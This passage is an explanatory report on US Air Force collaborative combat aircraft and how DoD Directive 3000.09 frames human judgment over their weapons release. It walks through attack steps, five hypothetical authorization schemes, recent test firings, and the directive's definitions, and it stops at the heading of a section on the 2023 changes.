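# Human judgment over weapons release by collaborative combat aircraft under DoD Directive 3000.09

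## What is a collaborative combat aircraft, and how does a weapon come to be fired from one?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that can carry weapons and flies missions under the direction of a pilot in a crewed fighter or another human controller. The US Air Force is buying two designs. Many people call them loyal wingmen, after the pilot who flies beside the leader of a formation. Software on board flies a CCA, whereas crews steer older drones such as the Predator by remote control. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave one of the new jets broad orders in flight and its software turned them into manoeuvres, ExecutiveGov reported. Because these aircraft will carry missiles, someone has to decide which parts of an attack the software may carry out and which a person must judge. The Pentagon's rule on the subject is DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems",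 which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Air Force wants CCAs to add to its numbers and reduce the risk to pilots. A CCA can carry extra sensors and missiles ahead of an F-35, or of the planned F-47, into places where a commander would hesitate to send a pilot. It should also be much cheaper. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September 2026 that a smaller drone, the Massed Modular Aircraft, should cost about half as much as a CCA and about a tenth as much as a fifth-generation fighter, a stealthy jet such as the F-35 (AVweb, *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032*). A CCA would therefore cost roughly a fifth as much as such a fighter. Officers also like the flexibility in basing, since CCAs may take off from different airfields than the crewed jets and meet them in the air, as *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell,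 2026) describes in its account of a panel of Air Force officers.

### Two designs and a fleet on paper

General Atomics, which also makes the Predator and the Reaper, builds the FQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril builds the FQ-44A Fury. F stands for fighter and Q for uncrewed. The prototypes' designations began with a Y (YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A), which many reports still use for the test aircraft. The General Atomics jet first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's was in flight testing by October, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). The most visible difference between them is that the Vengeance has an internal weapons bay, while the Fury carries its missiles outside. This matters mainly for stealth, since the internal bay makes the Vengeance harder to detect, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026).

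On 17 June 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced production contracts for both aircraft but declined to disclose the contracts' value or how many of each aircraft it had ordered, according to Military Times's *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The three published fleet figures are consistent because they refer to different points in time. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives Meink's figure of more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade and the service's eventual goal of about 1,000, with no date. In a speech on 14 September, Meink said the service intended to have "at least 500 of these in service by 2032". An Air Force announcement in October repeated this as 500 "combat-ready" aircraft within an overall fleet of 1,000, as Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22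 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

The number 1,000 is also used in a second sense. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* refers to 500 CCAs plus 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, and nobody has promised 1,000 CCAs by that year.

Even 500 is ambitious, because if the Air Force has little more than 150 at the end of the decade, it must add nearly 350 in about two years. Meink told the same audience that the goal depends on Congress. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force requested $996.5 million for procurement, $150 million in advance procurement for the following year and about $1.37 billion for research and development. It was the first request to include money for buying CCAs as well as developing them. Congress passed only a stopgap for the start of that fiscal year, which held spending largely at the previous level until 11 December 2026. At the end of November,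 General Atomics was still building aircraft with its own money while it waited for the government's funding plans to mature.

### The software that flies and the software that fights

At the panel Cantwell describes, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, distinguished two kinds of onboard software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft safely in the air and is closely tied to one airframe. Mission autonomy turns a pilot's orders into tactics. A fault in mission autonomy could direct an aircraft towards the wrong target even while it flies normally, whereas a fault in flight autonomy can cause a crash. General Atomics traced the crash of one of its prototypes in April 2026 to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, DefenseScoop reported.

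*F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (Air Force Times, 2026) describes a trial that shows the sort of work mission autonomy does. An F-22 pilot sent commands to an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA, and the drone flew to waypoints, held patrol patterns and made simulated attacks on airborne threats.

The Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. The June contracts put six companies into a six-year pool and paid three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) to start immediately. The Air Force is due to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned software standard that lets mission autonomy from different companies run on different aircraft. In early 2026, Collins software was flying on the General Atomics jet and Shield AI software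 on Anduril's, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

How much a given CCA does by itself therefore depends partly on its mission software. Two identical Furies with different software could handle the same order differently. The same Fury could also handle it differently from one day to the next if the Air Force can update the software as quickly as it wants to. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit works out how to use the aircraft, told the panel that he wants crews to fly, criticise the software, and have an improved version loaded the next day.

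### From first echo to last look

An attack on another aircraft has eight steps: detect, track, identify, decide, assign a shooter, release, guide and assess. Air forces divide the sequence in various ways, and the steps overlap in a real fight. Separating them is still useful because some have been automated in crewed fighters for decades and others hardly at all.

Software already handles detection in a fighter. The radar sends out pulses and receives echoes, and a processor compares each echo with the background noise and discards any that fall below a threshold. The pilot sees symbols on a display instead of the raw signal. A low threshold fills the display with false contacts, but a high one may keep a stealthy aircraft from ever appearing, so a setting an engineer chose years earlier affects which contacts the pilot can judge. Other sensors supplement the radar. The Air Force is working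 on an infrared system for the F-22 that tracks airborne threats without emitting a signal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Raptor*.

Tracking means joining successive detections into an estimate of one aircraft's position, speed and heading. Software does nearly all of this too, and it merges tracks from several aircraft over a datalink, a radio channel that carries data. Tracking can go wrong in ways the pilot will not notice. For example, two jets in tight formation may show up as one track.

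Identification is less automated. A fighter can send a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft with working equipment returns the right code. A missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, since an airliner or a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment cannot return the code either. Software can also compare a target's radar echo and emissions with a library of known types and suggest a match. A person then has to judge whether the evidence satisfies the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom a force may use its weapons. People also misidentify aircraft. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones at visual range and shot both down, killing 26 people.

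The pilot, or a commander on the radio, decides whether to attack, and software informs that decision. The fighter's computer calculates the greatest distance from which a missile could reach the target, and the shorter distance within which the target could not escape by turning and running. The pilot reads both distances on a display, but the decision to shoot also depends on things the display does not show, such as whether the other aircraft is attacking or going home.

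Somebody must then match missiles to targets, so that two aircraft do not fire at one enemy and leave another alone. Flight leaders usually do this by voice or datalink. Computers have long helped with it. The Navy's F-14, which entered service in the 1970s, had a system that ranked targets and could guide missiles at six of them at once. This step is more complex with several CCAs in a formation, because the software may divide targets among aircraft as well as among missiles.

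Pressing the release button starts an automatic sequence in which the aircraft passes target data to the missile, opens a bay door if it has one, and ejects or launches the weapon. In some bombing modes, the pilot holds the button down to consent to the release, and the computer chooses when to drop the bomb.

After release, the missile and the supporting aircraft share the guidance. Finally, somebody has to assess whether the shot worked. A track may vanish because the target was destroyed or because it dived out of the radar beam. In a crewed fighter, the pilot makes that assessment and decides whether to fire again.

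In a crewed fighter, the pilot who decides to fire also flies the aircraft into position and sees its sensor data. With a CCA, the person who decides is in another jet or on the ground and depends on a datalink for that data. Software has to manoeuvre the CCA between that person's commands.

### What the missile does after it leaves

Both CCA designs have test-fired the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that American fighters have carried since 1991. In the first part of its flight, the missile heads for the point where its computer predicts it will meet the target. It starts with data from the launching aircraft, tracks its own movement with inertial sensors, and receives corrections by datalink as the target moves. In the second part, a small radar in its nose switches on, searches the space ahead, locks on to an echo and guides the missile to it. The pilots' radio code for the start of this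 second part is "pitbull".

The missile needs both methods because the target can move a long way during the missile's flight. Suppose, for illustration, that the missile averages one kilometre per second and the target flies at 250 metres per second. The missile takes a minute to cover 60 kilometres, and the target travels 15 kilometres in that time. If the target turns ninety degrees just after the last correction, then twenty seconds later it is five kilometres along its new course, while the missile's computer places it five kilometres along the old one. The two positions are √(5² + 5²), or about seven, kilometres apart. A small nose radar may find nothing at the expected point, so the corrections matter most when the target is manoeuvring hard.

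If the corrections stop, the missile continues to the last predicted point and searches there with its radar. If a different aircraft is in that space, the seeker may lock on to it, because it searches for a suitable echo and cannot apply rules of engagement. Pilots guard against this by making sure, before they fire, that no friendly aircraft is near the target's path.

For more than three decades, then, crewed aircraft have fired missiles that do some of the target-finding after a person decides to shoot. The missile's radar searches a limited space, for seconds, for an aircraft that a person has already chosen. A CCA could patrol a large area for far longer and, with suitable software, propose or choose the target itself.

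### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually reduces all this to three phrases. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person orders it to. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody can intervene. "Loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a cycle of sensing and correcting.

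Phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" each describe one relationship between a person and a machine, but an attack has eight steps, and the person's role can change between them. A pilot who fires an AIM-120 is in the loop at release but, for most purposes, out of it once the missile's own radar takes over. A controller who approves a shot at a track that software has wrongly labelled hostile is also in the loop, but has exercised very little judgment. If a pilot picks out four enemy aircraft and lets the software choose when to fire each shot, some people will call that "in the loop" because a human chose every target, while others will call it "on the loop" because no human ordered any particular launch. A supervisor who has half a second to cancel a launch is on the loop only in name.

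Officials also use terms loosely. Meink called the same CCAs "semi-autonomous systems" in June 2026 and "autonomous fighters" in September, though the directive defines such terms by who selects the target. When a Fury fired an AIM-120 at a simulated target in July, the Air Force said in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) that the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White said that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person gives the order to fire and software does nearly everything else, as New Atlas described the shot in *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026). They would also be compatible if a pilot set the parameters well in advance and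 never saw the individual target, as long as setting the parameters counts as the decision to release.

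## How can a pilot authorize a shot from an uncrewed aircraft?

A person can decide to fire seconds before a missile leaves the aircraft, or long before any enemy has appeared. Five schemes cover most of the possibilities: shot-by-shot consent, target designation, group designation, area-and-time delegation and supervised defense. These labels are descriptive, not official. A CCA could switch between several schemes in one flight.

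One example illustrates all five. An F-22 pilot leads two Furies towards four enemy fighters, A, B, C and D, about 80 kilometres away. The Fury has one weapons mount under each wing, as Trevithick notes in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026). This example assumes that each mount holds one AIM-120, so the pilot has four missiles for four targets. D then turns for home, and the rules of engagement in this example forbid chasing it. Meanwhile, an unidentified fifth aircraft, E, flies into the area.

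### Approving each missile

Under shot-by-shot consent, a CCA needs the pilot's approval before each shot. The pilot sees the four tracks on a display, the evidence that each one is hostile, and a proposal, such as a shot at A by the first Fury, which is in range and ready. The pilot then decides whether to fire that missile at that aircraft now. If the pilot approves, the software only runs the release sequence and sends the missile its corrections.

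Each shot needs two messages over the datalink, a request from the CCA and a reply from the pilot. The request has to identify the track, the weapon and the time after which the shot is no longer worth taking. The reply has to match that request, or a late "yes" meant for one track could release a missile at another. Both messages are short, since a track number, a command and an expiry time fit into a few dozen bytes, whereas the live video a remote crew uses to steer a drone can take millions of bits per second.

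The pilot can withdraw consent until the moment of release, and a cautious design does not fire if the pilot doesn't respond. After release, withdrawal is much harder under any of the five schemes, because an AIM-120 will still search for a target even if the CCA stops sending it corrections.

In the example, the pilot approves shots at A, B and C, sees D turn away and never approves the fourth. E is safe as long as the pilot does not mistake it for an enemy. But approving each shot separately takes time. If each approval takes ten seconds, a fourth would come thirty seconds after the first. In that time, two groups of jets flying toward each other at 250 metres per second each would get 15 kilometres closer, and some of the enemy fighters may have fired.

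### Naming a target or a formation

With target designation, the pilot selects a target on the display and orders a CCA to attack it. The software then chooses the flight path, the moment of release and perhaps the number of missiles. Each order covers one target and includes a track number, permission to fire, a limit on missiles and an expiry time. The CCA needs no further approval to fire, but it should keep reporting its progress so the pilot can tell how much time is left to change the order.

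Time now passes between the human decision and the shot. If the Fury needs ninety seconds to get into position, A flies more than 20 kilometres in the meantime, and the situation the pilot judged may have changed. If the pilot designates D just before it turns for home, the pilot has to notice the turn and send a cancellation that arrives before the Fury fires. If the link fails, the consent lasts until it expires.

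Target designation also relies on the label "A" referring to the same target on both the crewed aircraft and the CCA. When two aircraft cross close together, tracking software can swap their labels, and the CCA then pursues the wrong one even though the order was valid. Swapping A and B does little harm here because both are legitimate targets, but swapping A and E could kill people whom nobody chose to attack.

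Under group designation, the pilot gives a single order covering all four fighters, and the software decides which Fury shoots at which fighter and in what order. There are six ways to split four targets evenly between two aircraft, and the software can revise the split as the fighters manoeuvre. A good display would show the pilot the planned pairings as well as the tracks.

Whether the order covers E depends on how it defines the group. A closed list of four track numbers would exclude E even if it flew right beside C. The order could instead describe the group, for instance as the formation at a certain position and heading, and the software would then have to determine whether E belongs to it. If the software included E, the pilot would have authorized an attack on an aircraft that was not there when the order went out.

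The pilot can spare D by removing it from the list or canceling the whole order. The software may then assign the missile meant for D to one of the other targets as a second shot, which the pilot may not want.

Some existing interfaces could let a pilot select either individual enemies or a whole formation. Lockheed Martin's *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* describes a touchscreen tablet with which the pilot of an F-35 or F-22 can direct several drones to engage enemies. Which of the two the pilot selects depends on the tablet's software.

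### Delegating an area, and defending against attack

Area-and-time delegation can begin before any targets appear on the pilot's display. On a map, the pilot outlines a box 50 kilometres on a side, sets a limit of ten minutes and specifies what the Furies may attack inside the box. The software then searches, identifies, decides, assigns and fires. The pilot's message is longer than in the other schemes because it has to contain the box's corners and altitudes, the start and end times, the target criteria and a cap on missiles, but it has to cross the link only once.

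A jet at 250 metres per second covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes. A fighter that was far beyond the range of the pilot's sensors when the pilot gave permission can therefore enter the box and be attacked before the permission expires. In the example, the Furies may attack A, B and C without further orders. They may also attack D until it leaves the box, unless the criteria exclude aircraft flying away.

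Whether the Furies attack E depends on the criteria. If the criteria allow an attack on any aircraft that fails to return a friendly code, E is in serious danger even if it is an airliner. If they also require a match with a known enemy type, E is safer, but the Furies will probably let some real enemies through. So whoever writes the criteria, possibly a planner on the ground the day before, makes much of the judgment.

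The pilot can cancel the delegation, shrink the box or let the time run out. Designers also have to decide what the CCA should do if the link drops. If it stops attacking as soon as it loses contact, the pilot keeps the power to withdraw consent, but an enemy with a good jammer could stop its attacks. If it carries on until the ten minutes are up, it is harder to stop by jamming, but the pilot can't call it off while the link is down.

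Supervised defense limits the software to threats against the formation and gives it much less time to act. Warships have used this kind of defense for decades, with weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically while the crew watches. The pilot would switch on such a mode before the fight. If B then fired at one of the Furies, the software would classify the threat, choose a response and carry it out. The pilot would see a warning, perhaps with a countdown, and could decide only whether to stop the response.

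The countdown would be short. A missile flying at 1 kilometre per second arrives 20 seconds after the Fury first detects it at 20 kilometres. If the Fury has to respond 12 seconds before impact, the pilot has 8 seconds to read the warning, judge it and send a veto.

Under shot-by-shot consent, the CCA holds its fire if the pilot's reply is lost. But under supervised defense, the pilot has sent permission in advance, so the shot goes ahead if a veto is lost.

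D is flying away and threatens nobody, so the software should leave it alone. E is almost certainly safe if only missiles count as threats. But hitting one air-to-air missile with another is difficult, so planners might prefer to let the Furies shoot at the aircraft that attacked them, or at any aircraft that approaches as if to attack. A lost transport plane could approach that way by accident. A broad definition of a threat can therefore turn a narrow defensive mode into something close to area-and-time delegation. The definition may also affect whether senior Pentagon officials have to approve the weapon.

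### "Live, live, die"

In November 2022, before the Air Force had chosen either aircraft, its officers told reporters at a Pentagon round table how they saw the pilot's role. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, then a director of plans at Air Force headquarters, imagined an airman telling the drone which potential targets to destroy and which to leave alone, in words like "live, live, die". He also said that a person would consent to weapons leaving the aircraft.

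Major General Scott Jobe of Air Combat Command, which trains and equips the Air Force's fighter units, said a person would pick out a particular track, communicate with the collaborative combat aircraft and then have it engage. He expected the pilot to do this by designating the track on a screen or pressing a button in the cockpit, "at least early on", and said the Air Force was still exploring the interface. He thought some electronic or cyber attacks might also need human approval, since they could do as much damage as a missile if they went wrong.

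"Live, live, die" is a form of target designation. The pilot judges each contact, and marking one "die" gives the CCA permission to attack it. In the example, the pilot would mark A, B and C "die" and D "live".

But Kunkel did not say whether "die" is the final consent or whether the CCA must ask again before it fires, which would require the pilot to approve each shot. Jobe's comparison of a CCA to an extension of the pilot's weapons bay suggests the second reading, since a fighter pilot presses the release button for each missile. But Jobe also said that a human would be "in or on the loop", and a pilot who is only on the loop does not have to approve every launch.

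It is also unclear what happens to a contact that the pilot has not marked, such as E, which arrives after the pilot has finished marking. If the CCA must spare unmarked contacts, E is safe and the pilot is still designating targets. If the CCA may attack unmarked aircraft that meet some criterion, the pilot is only making exceptions to a delegation that covers an area and a period of time. Kunkel's promise that a person consents to weapons release makes the first reading far more likely, but a brief remark at a round table is weak evidence of how a weapon will work four years later.

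### Two missiles and no real targets

The Air Force has announced two missile firings by its CCA prototypes, both at targets that existed only in software. In the first, one Anduril Fury fired one AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. The Air Force announced the shot on 15 July without giving its date, but the official photograph's identifier in Air Force Materiel Command's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* begins with 260710, which suggests 10 July. In earlier trials, the team had checked the aircraft's handling with an inert missile attached. It then checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely, according to the Air Force.

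The missile was real, but accounts differ on whether it had a warhead. An Air Force spokesperson called it inert, as Stassis reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). "Inert" must have meant that it had no warhead, because its motor worked. According to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026), yellow and brown bands on the missile indicated an explosive warhead and fuel. That reading relied on a poor image, so the spokesperson's statement deserves more weight.

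Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) quotes General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, as saying that the missile "was tracking the target". He declined to give details, citing operational security. The target was a simulated aircraft, which returns no radar echo, so the missile was presumably following data sent to it. The test therefore demonstrated the launch and the chain of commands much better than the missile's final search.

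A human operator consented to the release. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, told Breaking Defense that the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator "tasked the aircraft to engage the target", and the Fury then fired. New Atlas reported that the operator was on the ground, but the Air Force has not said where the operator was, what the display showed or how long the Fury waited between the order and the launch.

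That delay affects which of the five schemes the test fits. If the Fury fired as soon as the order arrived, the operator in effect approved the shot itself, but if the software chose when to fire, the test was an example of target designation. Shushnar's wording fits either. His account also differs from that of New Atlas, which reported that the aircraft's computer sought out the target. Shushnar said the software received a track, but he did not say where the track came from.

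A Vengeance followed in November, releasing an AIM-120 from its internal bay on the China Lake range in California, again at a digital target (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026). The preparations were much the same as for the Fury and included a check that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. General Atomics did not disclose who consented to the release, or whether that person was in the air or on the ground. The Air Force had said in July that a human operator always makes this decision, so a person presumably ordered the release, but the company's account does not show which scheme the test used.

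Other countries have gone further by firing at physical targets. Trevithick reports that in December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma fired at a target drone and an Australian MQ-28 hit one. A real target can turn unexpectedly or fly close to another aircraft, and a pilot's consent is most likely to become outdated when that happens.

### Flights without missiles

In early October 2026, an F-22 and one Fury took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and met in the air. The F-22's pilot sent the Fury an updated mission plan over a tactical datalink, and the demonstration lasted several hours, according to Libertad Digital's *El futuro del combate aéreo pasa una prueba fundamental* (2026), which relays a report by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The combat tasks were simulated. The Air Force did not disclose the tasks, the Fury's manoeuvres or whose autonomy software it used, according to Airforce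 Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

The published accounts of the flight show that a fighter pilot can change a Fury's orders in flight. They do not mention any weapon, real or simulated, or identify who would have consented to a release. An updated mission plan could contain a single track number or the corners of a box 50 kilometres wide, so the flight is compatible with every scheme from target designation to area-and-time delegation.

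Earlier flights used an MQ-20 in place of a CCA. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled one over Nevada with a tablet. By the next trial, in February 2026, the team had put government autonomy software on the F-22 and replaced the tablet with a new pilot interface, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. A General Atomics vice president had conceded that managing a tablet is very hard while flying a fighter and operating its weapons.

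An awkward interface does the most harm when the pilot must approve each shot, because the pilot has to use it for every missile. It could push crews towards schemes that require fewer orders, even if nobody makes a policy decision to delegate more. The threats in the February flight were simulated, and SlashGear does not report whether the pilot approved each simulated attack. Libertad Digital reports that in May an F-35 on the ground directed another MQ-20 in flight.

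The Navy is developing its own CCAs and has also used stand-ins for them. In September 2026, at the Point Mugu range in California, a team sent one MQ-20 a mission plan specifying what to do and when, and the aircraft carried it out (Ceder, 2026). Ceder's account mentions no weapons, targets or consent to release, and the Navy presented the event as a test of information-sharing.

An earlier Navy test resembled combat more closely. On 11 December 2025, also at Point Mugu, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two BQM-177As, jet-powered drones that the Navy normally uses as targets. According to Southern Maryland News Net, the drones were real, but their leader was a virtual F/A-18 and their opponents were two simulated aircraft. The virtual F/A-18 ordered the drones to defend set patrol locations, and when the simulated opponents tried to enter those areas, the drones responded as ordered.

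The order in that test named places to defend and, as far as the published account shows, no particular enemy. Area-and-time delegation starts from the same kind of order, but the test may not have used it. The drones may only have moved to block the intruders, or they may have requested permission from the virtual F/A-18 before each simulated shot. The account does not mention simulated weapons or identify who, if anyone, approved their release.

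## What does the Pentagon's directive require of human judgment?

The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), does not forbid any of the five schemes. Its central rule, paragraph 1.2.a, requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite within 90 days, but the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

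### A rule about design

Paragraph 1.2.a governs how the Air Force designs a weapon, and a separate paragraph governs how people use it. A Fury with excellent controls and displays could comply with the design rule even if a tired pilot approved every shot without looking. But paragraph 2.9 makes each service responsible for the training and tactics that go with a weapon, and for certifying that its operators have learned to exercise the required judgment.

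The design rule covers commanders as well as operators. The glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which fits both an F-22 pilot directing two Furies and a controller on the ground. It has no entry for "commander", and paragraph 1.2.a does not specify how commanders and operators should divide the judgment between them. A commander might decide in the morning which area to clear and which types of aircraft to attack, and leave the pilot to switch the Furies on and watch them. Whether that division satisfies the rule depends on what "appropriate" means.

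DoD Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. Its design rule covers autonomous weapons, which by definition can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, so requiring approval for every shot would ban them. The directive instead requires senior review for many of them.

The directive covers non-kinetic force, which would include jamming, but excludes cyberspace capabilities. If some cyber attacks need human approval, as Jobe thought they might, another rule would have to require it.

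### Who selects the target

The definitions depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify aircraft, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, determine when to fire and guide the missile to its target. If the F-22 pilot designates A and the first Fury determines when to fire, the Fury is operating as a semi-autonomous weapon. It would also be semi-autonomous if it needed the pilot's approval before firing each missile.

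The definition also includes missiles that lock on after launch, such as the AIM-120, if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that when the seeker switches on, only the selected targets are in its search area. The missile's category therefore depends partly on how pilots fire it. A pilot who launched an AIM-120 into empty sky, hoping its radar would find a target, would not meet this condition.

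Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention. Area-and-time delegation makes the Furies autonomous in this sense, because the pilot who drew the box has not selected targets A, B or C and may not know they exist.

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed so that an operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon malfunctions. Supervised defense is meant to work this way, but a pilot can do little about an AIM-120 after launch, so nearly all of the supervision has to happen in the few seconds before launch. The directive sets no minimum length for that period.

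Group designation is harder to classify. The glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete group, and its first example is "a particular flight of enemy aircraft". A, B, C and D flying together would qualify, so the pilot could select all four with one order and the Furies would still be semi-autonomous while they divided up the shots. A type of aircraft does not qualify, so an order to attack every fighter of a certain model inside the box would make the Furies autonomous, even if these four were the only such fighters there. If the software added E to the group, it would have selected a target itself.

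Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. He led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, which used the term without defining it and so left people unsure how much a semi-autonomous weapon could do by itself.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what its makers and users *intend* it to do. A CCA such as the Fury would therefore fit both definitions if its software could pick targets unaided but its crews had orders always to pick them themselves.

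### Limits, displays and care

Once a person has permitted an engagement, paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) requires the weapon to complete it within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intended. Otherwise the weapon must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. If the ten minutes run out while a Fury is still manoeuvring behind C, the Fury must break off or get more input from the pilot. If jamming has cut the link to the pilot, it must break off.

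Scharre correctly concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the bounds can be very wide, because the directive sets no maximum for either. A weapon allowed to operate across a whole sea for ten hours would still be bounded.

Circumstances can also change inside the box before the time runs out. The United States submitted a paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), to UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper explains that even an attack on an authorized target could be "unintended" if the facts change significantly after the authorization, for example because the two sides agree to a ceasefire. D's turn for home is a much smaller change, but the rules of engagement in the example forbid chasing it, so the same reasoning should apply.

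The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure for an acceptable level. It states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It counts human error, jamming, decoys and faulty software among the possible causes of failure.

Paragraph 1.2.a.(3) requires that trained operators can readily understand the system's controls and displays, for instance because these show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. The controls and displays must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements would remove some of the ambiguity in "live, live, die", because the display would have to make clear whether the Fury will request approval again before it fires.

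But system status is mostly information about the Fury. A display could show its fuel, missiles and current task without showing why the software identified E as hostile. Another paragraph of the directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. That requirement might cover the evidence for an identification, but it does not require the pilot to see that evidence before a shot.

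Paragraph 1.2.b requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates one of these weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The law of war requires attackers to aim only at military targets and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), another paper for the UN talks, places these obligations on people. The person who fires a missile must use it lawfully, even though the missile itself does not have to determine whether its target is lawful.

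If a planner writes the Furies' target criteria the day before a mission, this duty could therefore apply to the planner as well as the pilot. Hitting the wrong aircraft does not necessarily mean that someone has broken the law. The 2017 paper treats accidents and equipment malfunctions as outside the law of war's prohibitions, even when they kill civilians, and holds that decision-makers should be judged on what they knew at the time. If the Furies shot down E and it proved to be an airliner, investigators would have to ask what the pilot and the planner knew about civilian traffic and the software's error rate.

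### The official meaning of "appropriate"

The 2018 paper gives the fullest official explanation of "appropriate", which it calls "a flexible term". The right level of human judgment can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare, the circumstances and even between functions of the same weapon. For a CCA, a high level of human judgment might be appropriate for deciding that an aircraft is hostile, and almost none for choosing the exact second to release the missile.

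The United States argued that less human involvement is sometimes better, citing the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air defense system. Each can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. This is a good argument for letting a Fury defend itself against missiles. It is weaker for attacks on aircraft, because speed doesn't help determine whether the target is an enemy.

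The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike may control every part of the weapon but exercise little judgment. Automation can improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which leaves the operator more time to understand the situation. It can even help by taking control away, as in the paper's example of an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control when the danger has passed.

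The button example shows that a person can approve every missile without exercising judgment. But the ground-collision example is weaker evidence than it seems, because software designers can safely assume that a pilot does not want to hit the ground but cannot assume that the pilot wants to shoot down D.

The United States applied the same reasoning against other countries' calls for a standard of "meaningful human control". It argued that the term means different things to different people, and that controls vary so much between weapons that lessons from one may not apply to another. It also argued that control is only a means of using force lawfully and as intended. The United States holds that the directive deliberately permits weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions", and the paper suggests two ways to use them responsibly. A commander could confine the weapon to an area that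 is itself a military target, such as an enemy headquarters, or program it to attack only things with a distinctive military signature, such as a certain radar signal.

The first method does not transfer well to air combat, because a block of airspace is not a military target and an airliner can fly through it. A signature works better, since airliners do not carry fighter radars, but an enemy could evade it by switching off his radar.

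The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) went further and proposed that militaries may lawfully use weapons against targets the operator did not know about when activating them, as would happen with the Furies in their assigned area. Under the proposal, the weapon must be reliable enough to direct force at military targets, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive, and users must take feasible precautions, such as warning civilian air traffic and monitoring the weapon.

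The 2020 paper also comes closest to a practical test of when a pilot can reasonably rely on the software's identification. The test depends on how often the software mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight the pilot gives its assessment compared with other information, and how urgent the decision is. A pilot facing an immediate attack can reasonably rely on the software more than a pilot who has several minutes to check.

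Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who will determine it. The first complaint is correct, because the directive is deliberately flexible. The second is only partly fair, because senior officials check the design of weapons that go to review, though the Air Force would presumably decide mostly for itself whether a semi-autonomous CCA meets the standard. A June 2026 defense bill reused the directive's wording on human judgment without detailing what that judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

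### What changed in 2023

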